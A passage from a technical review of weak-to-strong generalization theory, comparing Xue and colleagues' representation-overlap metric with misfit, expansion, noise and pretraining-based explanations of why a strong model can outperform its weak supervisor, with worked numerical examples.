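Xue and colleagues compared the metric with size and dimension but not with the weak model's test error, the most obvious alternative. A more accurate weak model provides better labels, so it should produce a better strong model under almost any theory. Its representation probably also covers more of what the strong model can express. In the worked example, the overlap metric is √(1 − η), the weak model's error is 1 − η and the strong model's error is (1 − η)², so the metric and the weak model's error would both rank the weak models in exactly the order of the resulting strong models' errors. The reported correlations could therefore arise even if the metric mostly measures how good the weak model is. A sharper test would be to compare weak models with nearly equal errors and check whether the metric still predicts which of them leads to the better strong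 model.

If the metric is only a substitute for the weak model's error, it wasn't needed for the Qwen-7B results, because the labelled test data used for tuning could also have been used to measure the weak models' errors directly. It would still be useful in a setting without any labels, where that error can't be measured.

All three experiments compare the metric with Err_w2s, not with the gain. In a lay summary for the conference, Xue and colleagues write that their quantity determines "how much performance gain is possible", a stronger claim than either the theorem or the experiments support. In the worked example, the metric falls steadily from 0.89 at η = 0.2 to 0.32 at η = 0.9, while the gain first rises and then falls. The metric therefore doesn't rank weak models by gain, and on its own it can't show whether the strong model will outperform its supervisor.

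The experiments also don't show how to choose between strong models, because each uses only one. The metric would be a poor guide for that choice without the strong ceiling's error, because a strong model that learns nothing gets a score of zero, which is the best possible.

The metric requires the supervisor's internal representations, which are available when one AI model supervises another and the user has access to both. A human supervisor provides labels but no vectors from which to build P_w. One could train a model to imitate the person's judgements and use its representations instead, but the metric would then reflect what that model can express, which may differ from what the person understands.

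## How the theory compares with other explanations of the gain

The overlap metric ranks weak models by the error of a strong model trained on their labels, but it doesn't measure how much the strong model improves on each weak model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur addressed this gain directly in an earlier paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They proved that under certain conditions the strong model improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree. Other explanations, based on the structure of the data or on noise in the weak model's training, are largely compatible with Theorem 3.8, but noise can reverse the overlap metric's ranking.

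### Disagreement between the two models

Charikar and colleagues define the misfit as the mean squared difference between the predictions of the weak model and the weak-to-strong model on new data. Their main theorem is:

Err_w2s ≤ Err_w − misfit

It assumes that the strong model could express the true labels exactly and that training finds the best fit to the weak model over the whole population. The functions the strong model can learn must also form a convex set, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Linear functions on a fixed representation satisfy this condition.

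The proof treats each function as a point and the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The weak-to-strong model is the point in the strong model's set closest to the weak model, and the truth is another point in that set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the weak-to-strong model to the other two points meet at an angle of at least 90°. The squared distance from the weak model to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For linear functions without a penalty, the angle is exactly 90°, so the gain equals the misfit.

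The worked example with η = 0.6 confirms this. The weak model predicts 0.6y + √0.24·ζ and the strong model trained on its labels predicts 0.6y. They differ by √0.24·ζ, which has a mean square of 0.24, equal to the gain of 0.40 − 0.16. However, one has to measure the disagreement on new data, because the strong model has memorised the weak labels on the training examples and the disagreement there is close to zero.

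With a perfect strong ceiling and no penalty, Err_w2s is the prediction gap, and the two theories combine into one equation:

Err_w = PredGap + misfit

In the example, the weak model's error of 0.40 consists of 0.16 that the strong model copies and 0.24 that it drops. Xue and colleagues calculate the copied part from the two models' representations, and this explains why a strong model drops more of one weak model's errors than of another's. Charikar and colleagues measure the dropped part after training. Charikar and colleagues' theorem places no condition on the weak model, so it could apply to a human supervisor, who has no representation from which to compute P_w. The finite-sample version has extra error terms that shrink only if the sample is large compared with the complexity of what the strong model can learn, so it gives no useful guarantee for a strong model that can memorise any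 labels. Xue and colleagues' theorem on benign overfitting covers that case.

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments with linear layers on MolBERT, which Xue and colleagues later extended to more weak models, the gain closely followed the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also used their theorem to choose between strong models trained by different supervisors. They subtracted the misfit from each weak model's error and picked the strong model with the lowest result. On the Lipop dataset, this rule found the best of eight models, and their published averages give a rank correlation of 0.93 between its predictions and the actual errors. The actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than predicted, which the theory allows when the strong model can't express the labels exactly. The rule requires the weak model's true error and a full training run for each candidate, while computing the overlap metric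 requires neither.

Disagreement between the two models can mean a loss in accuracy as well as a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that the model with the better representation supervised the one with the worse, the trained model's loss in accuracy roughly equaled the disagreement between the two. The same happened without a swap when they had little data for pretraining, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Whether disagreement means improvement depends on how well the strong model can express the task, and checking that requires labels.

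Charikar and colleagues proved their result only for squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended it to classification with cross-entropy. Xue and colleagues used that loss in their language experiments, but their theory does not cover it.

### The structure of the data

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the gain by how correctly and wrongly labelled examples relate to each other. In its main example, the supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A negative review may contain "incredible" and get the wrong label, but many of its paraphrases get the right one. A strong model that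 gives paraphrases the same label can't reproduce the wrong label without also mislabelling those paraphrases, so the model that best fits the weak labels corrects some of the wrong ones.

A number c, the expansion, measures how closely the two kinds of example are connected. If c is 0.85, a group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least 42% of the wrongly labelled ones. (This only has to hold for sufficiently large groups of the kind that the strong model can produce.) Let α be the share of wrong weak labels and D the share of weak labels with which the strong model disagrees. Lang and colleagues prove that the strong model's error is at most

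D + α(1 − 3c/2)

plus a term for examples on which the model treats neighbours differently. With c = 0, the bound would be D + α, which is true of any classifier and can't show a gain.

They tested this with a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong on 11% and the measured expansion was 0.85. The classifier disagreed with 12% of the weak labels, and its true error was 4%, close to the 5% that a tighter version of the bound gave. Among positive reviews the rule was wrong on 33% and the expansion was only 0.50. There the bound was 37% and the classifier's error 35%, so it did no better than the rule. (These are the worst results from five training runs.)

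Xue and colleagues object that such explanations leave out benign overfitting. This applies to the mechanism more than to the inequality, because D is a share of the whole labelled population. A strong model that memorises its training labels could still have a large D on new data and satisfy the inequality. But it would have fit the mistakes in those labels, and Lang and colleagues attribute the gain to the strong model's inability to do that.

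In both theories, whether there is a gain depends on the strong model's representation. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier with one weight per word could reproduce the rule, including its mistakes, by giving large weights to "incredible" and "horrible". In Xue and colleagues' terms, such a strong model can express the rule's errors through its principal representation. Lang and colleagues also cover how the strong model performs on inputs that the supervisor never labels, which Theorem 3.8 leaves out. On reviews where the rule gave no label, the classifier's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

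In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) trace this expansion to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that the weak model can't use. The weak model labels such an example correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from it. This suggests that selecting data with many such examples could improve weak supervision. Xue and colleagues only compare models on a given dataset, so their theory doesn't offer a similar way to choose the data.

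In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) analyse benign overfitting in a single kind of classification task. Their setting is narrower than that of Xue and colleagues, which allows them to say more about sample size. They derive conditions under which the strong model becomes almost perfectly accurate and others under which it does no better than guessing, and these conditions depend partly on the number of weak labels. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.8 gives no threshold for the number of labels because it describes only the limit of large samples.

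### Noise in the weak model's training

The theories above mostly attribute the gain to what the weak model lacks. Dong and colleagues instead study tasks that both models can express well, where the strong model gains by averaging out part of the noise in the weak model's training.

The size of this gain depends on six quantities. The weak model trains on n true labels that contain random noise with variance σ², and the strong model trains on N weak labels. The weak model's representation has d_w directions and the strong model's has d_s. The correlation dimension d_sw measures how many directions they share. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets, so a fully shared direction counts as one and a perpendicular one as zero. With errors measured against the noise-free truth, noise contributes:

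- σ² · d_w/n to the weak model's error
- σ² · [d_sw/n + ((d_w − d_sw)/n) · (d_s/N)] to the weak-to-strong model's error

(The exact formulas for Gaussian representations have n − d_w − 1 in place of n, which raises both errors by the same factor.)

Suppose d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_sw = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000, with error measured in units of σ². The weak model's error is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The strong model inherits 10/1,000 = 0.01 of this through the shared directions. The other 90 directions contribute 0.09 to the weak model's error, and the strong model multiplies this by 20/2,000, leaving 0.0009. Its total error is 0.0109, about a ninth of the weak model's. More weak labels would barely help, because the inherited 0.01 doesn't depend on N.

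Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to recognise a car's brand. The weak model uses the overall design, which takes many features to describe, and the strong model uses the logo. The weak model's errors in interpreting designs are nearly unrelated to the logos, so these errors average out.

### Whether dissimilar models help or hurt

Dong and colleagues conclude that differences between the models are useful, whereas Xue and colleagues find that the strong model does best when the weak model covers what the strong model can express. Neither paper cites the other, but the results are compatible because they concern different directions. In Dong and colleagues' account, the strong model benefits from lacking directions that the weak model uses, while in Xue and colleagues' account it is harmed when the weak model lacks directions that the strong model has and the true labels depend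 on. Theorem 3.8 also includes a benefit of the kind Dong and colleagues describe, since in the worked example the strong model drops the error in ζ because it has no direction for ζ.

The two theories also deal with different sources of error. Statisticians divide a model's error into bias, which remains however much data the model gets, and variance, which comes from the particular sample. Variance vanishes under the conditions of Theorem 3.8, so the theorem describes bias. Dong and colleagues assume that both models can express the task almost perfectly, so most of the error in their setting is variance. They prove only an upper limit on bias and leave the strong model's advantage in bias as an open problem. Xue and colleagues' theorem gives an asymptotic answer to much of that problem.

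The label-free metric doesn't follow this division as neatly. Suppose we have to choose between two weak models that can both express the task. Each has 100 directions, and the other numbers are as before. Model A shares 10 of the strong model's 20 directions and misses the other 10 entirely, while model B covers all 20. With very little regularisation, the theories give these results:

| | Weak model A | Weak model B |
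|---|---|---|
| Shared directions (d_sw) | 10 | 20 |
| Weak model's error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weak-to-strong model's error | 0.0109 | 0.0208 |
| Prediction gap with unlimited data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap metric | 1 | 0 |

The metric gives model A the worst possible score and model B the best, although A produces the better strong model. Corollary 5.1 remains true, since it only sets an upper limit on the prediction gap. The metric fails as a ranking because the 10 directions that A misses are irrelevant to the task, and without labels the metric can't take this into account. (The problem would be smaller if those directions had little variance, because soft projections give them less weight.)

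A larger training set would reduce the advantage of model A. With 10,000 true labels instead of 1,000, the strong models' errors would be only 0.00109 and 0.00208. But any part of the labels that a weak model can't express would cause as much error as before. The metric should therefore work best when the weak models have plenty of training data but representations of very different quality. This may be why it did well in Xue and colleagues' experiments, where the weak models varied greatly in size, pretraining or design.

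Dong and colleagues' experiments support their account where noise dominates. In simulations with a 100-dimensional strong model and a 200-dimensional weak model, the strong model outperformed its supervisor when the noise was large. It could fail to when they reduced the noise variance to about the size of the models' approximation errors. They also trained models to estimate people's ages from photographs, with a CLIP image model as the strong model and five ResNet image classifiers as weak models. The performance gap recovered tended to be higher when the models shared a smaller fraction of the weak model's directions, and it also rose when the researchers added noise to the labels.

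A high share of the gap recovered doesn't necessarily mean a low Err_w2s, because the share also depends on the weak model's error. But Dong and colleagues also report the strong model's error when trained directly on the n true labels, divided by Err_w2s. Since the strong model was always the same, for a given n this ratio ranks the ResNets by Err_w2s, as Xue and colleagues' experiments do. It too tended to be higher for ResNets less similar to the strong model. The evidence covers only five weak models, and the fraction of a weak model's directions shared with the strong model isn't the same as the overlap metric. Calculating the metric for these ResNets would be a good test of whether it ranks them wrongly when noise matters.

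If true labels are available, a gain over the weak model is not enough reason to use weak supervision, because training the strong model directly on those labels may do better. In the example above, the strong model would have an error of about 20/1,000 = 0.02 if it trained on the 1,000 true labels. Weak supervision from model A gives a lower error than this, and supervision from model B gives a slightly higher one.

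### Representations that change during training

Later theories relax the assumption that the strong model's representation stays fixed. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, count Xue and colleagues' theory among abstract frameworks that don't analyse gradient-based training. They study a two-layer network that learns to predict a reward. Pretraining gives the strong model an s-dimensional subspace that contains the direction relevant to the task, but the model has to find that direction by training on a transformed version of the weak model's outputs. The number of training steps grows roughly as s^1.5 and doesn't depend on the input dimension d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, this is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

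Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model learns the task, but not that it outperforms its supervisor, because they guarantee only that it finds the direction about as accurately as the weak model does. They also find that weak supervision preserves what the strong model knows about other tasks, while standard fine-tuning on true rewards can destroy it. This matters for Theorem 3.8 because its proof subtracts the strong ceiling from the weak-to-strong model and relies on both having the same representation. If true and weak labels change the representation in different ways, the difference between the two models no longer depends only on the weak model's errors.

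In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine where a useful representation comes from. In their model, the label is a nonlinear function of the input along one unknown direction, which the strong model must find by gradient descent. They prove that if the function is difficult enough, a strong model with random initial weights learns essentially nothing, even from true labels, so the strong ceiling is worse than the weak model. The equivalent case in Xue and colleagues' theory is a strong model with no useful principal directions. Its prediction gap is zero, but its gain is negative.

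Pretraining helps by starting the strong model in a region around the right direction. In that region, training on weak labels moves the model closer as long as its distance from the right direction exceeds φ/μ, where φ is the largest error that the weak labels introduce into the gradient and μ measures how strongly the true task pulls the model towards that direction. The model therefore improves at first, then stops at a level set by the weak model. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues could guarantee this only within 0.6° to 6.1° of the right direction, but in simulations the region extended to about 50°.

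They then tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models as strong models. Early checkpoints didn't outperform their supervisors, and the gain appeared fairly abruptly during pretraining. The gain also correlated with how well the model represented concepts as single directions. These experiments complement Xue and colleagues', which varied the weak model's pretraining and kept the strong model fixed. The checkpoint results support the general idea that representations determine the result, but they don't test the overlap metric.

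### Regularisation, the number of weak labels and changes in the data

Moniri and Hassani (NeurIPS 2025) attribute the gain to regularisation. In Oliveira and Paquette's summary, the strong model in a linear setting can outperform its supervisor because it is better regularised, especially if its representation suits the task. Theorem 3.8 includes a penalty for each model but can't reproduce this kind of gain. In its formula, lowering the weak model's penalty always reduces the weak model's error, so a weak model can never have too little regularisation. When data are limited and noisy, however, too small a penalty can make the weak model fit noise, some of which the strong model's own penalty may then remove.

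The number of weak labels can have a similar effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse a case where both models have the same features and training method. With too few labels, the strong model learns too little of the task, and with too many, it also learns the weak model's noise. Once there are as many labels as features, it can reproduce the weak model exactly. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' formula, which gives both models the same error if their directions are identical and N is at least the number of features.

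Zeinalpour and Najafi describe Xue and colleagues as assuming that the strong model can represent more than the weak one. Theorem 3.8 doesn't require this, since it applies to any two decomposable representations. But it can predict a gain only when the representations differ, so it still doesn't cover Zeinalpour and Najafi's result. They also cite Busbridge and colleagues' large study of language models, in which the gain eventually disappeared as the number of weak labels increased, even when the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor.

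Theorem 3.8 assumes that both training samples and the test data come from the same population. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues study how weak-to-strong generalization can fail under spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in some data but not in general. If such a correlation is stronger in the weak model's training data than in the strong model's, the weak model relies on the feature too much. Its errors on the strong model's examples are then no longer (I − P_w)ŷ, because that expression assumes that the two models' training data have the same statistics. The overlap metric doesn't reflect this problem, since it is computed only from the pretrained representations and the strong model's unlabelled inputs.
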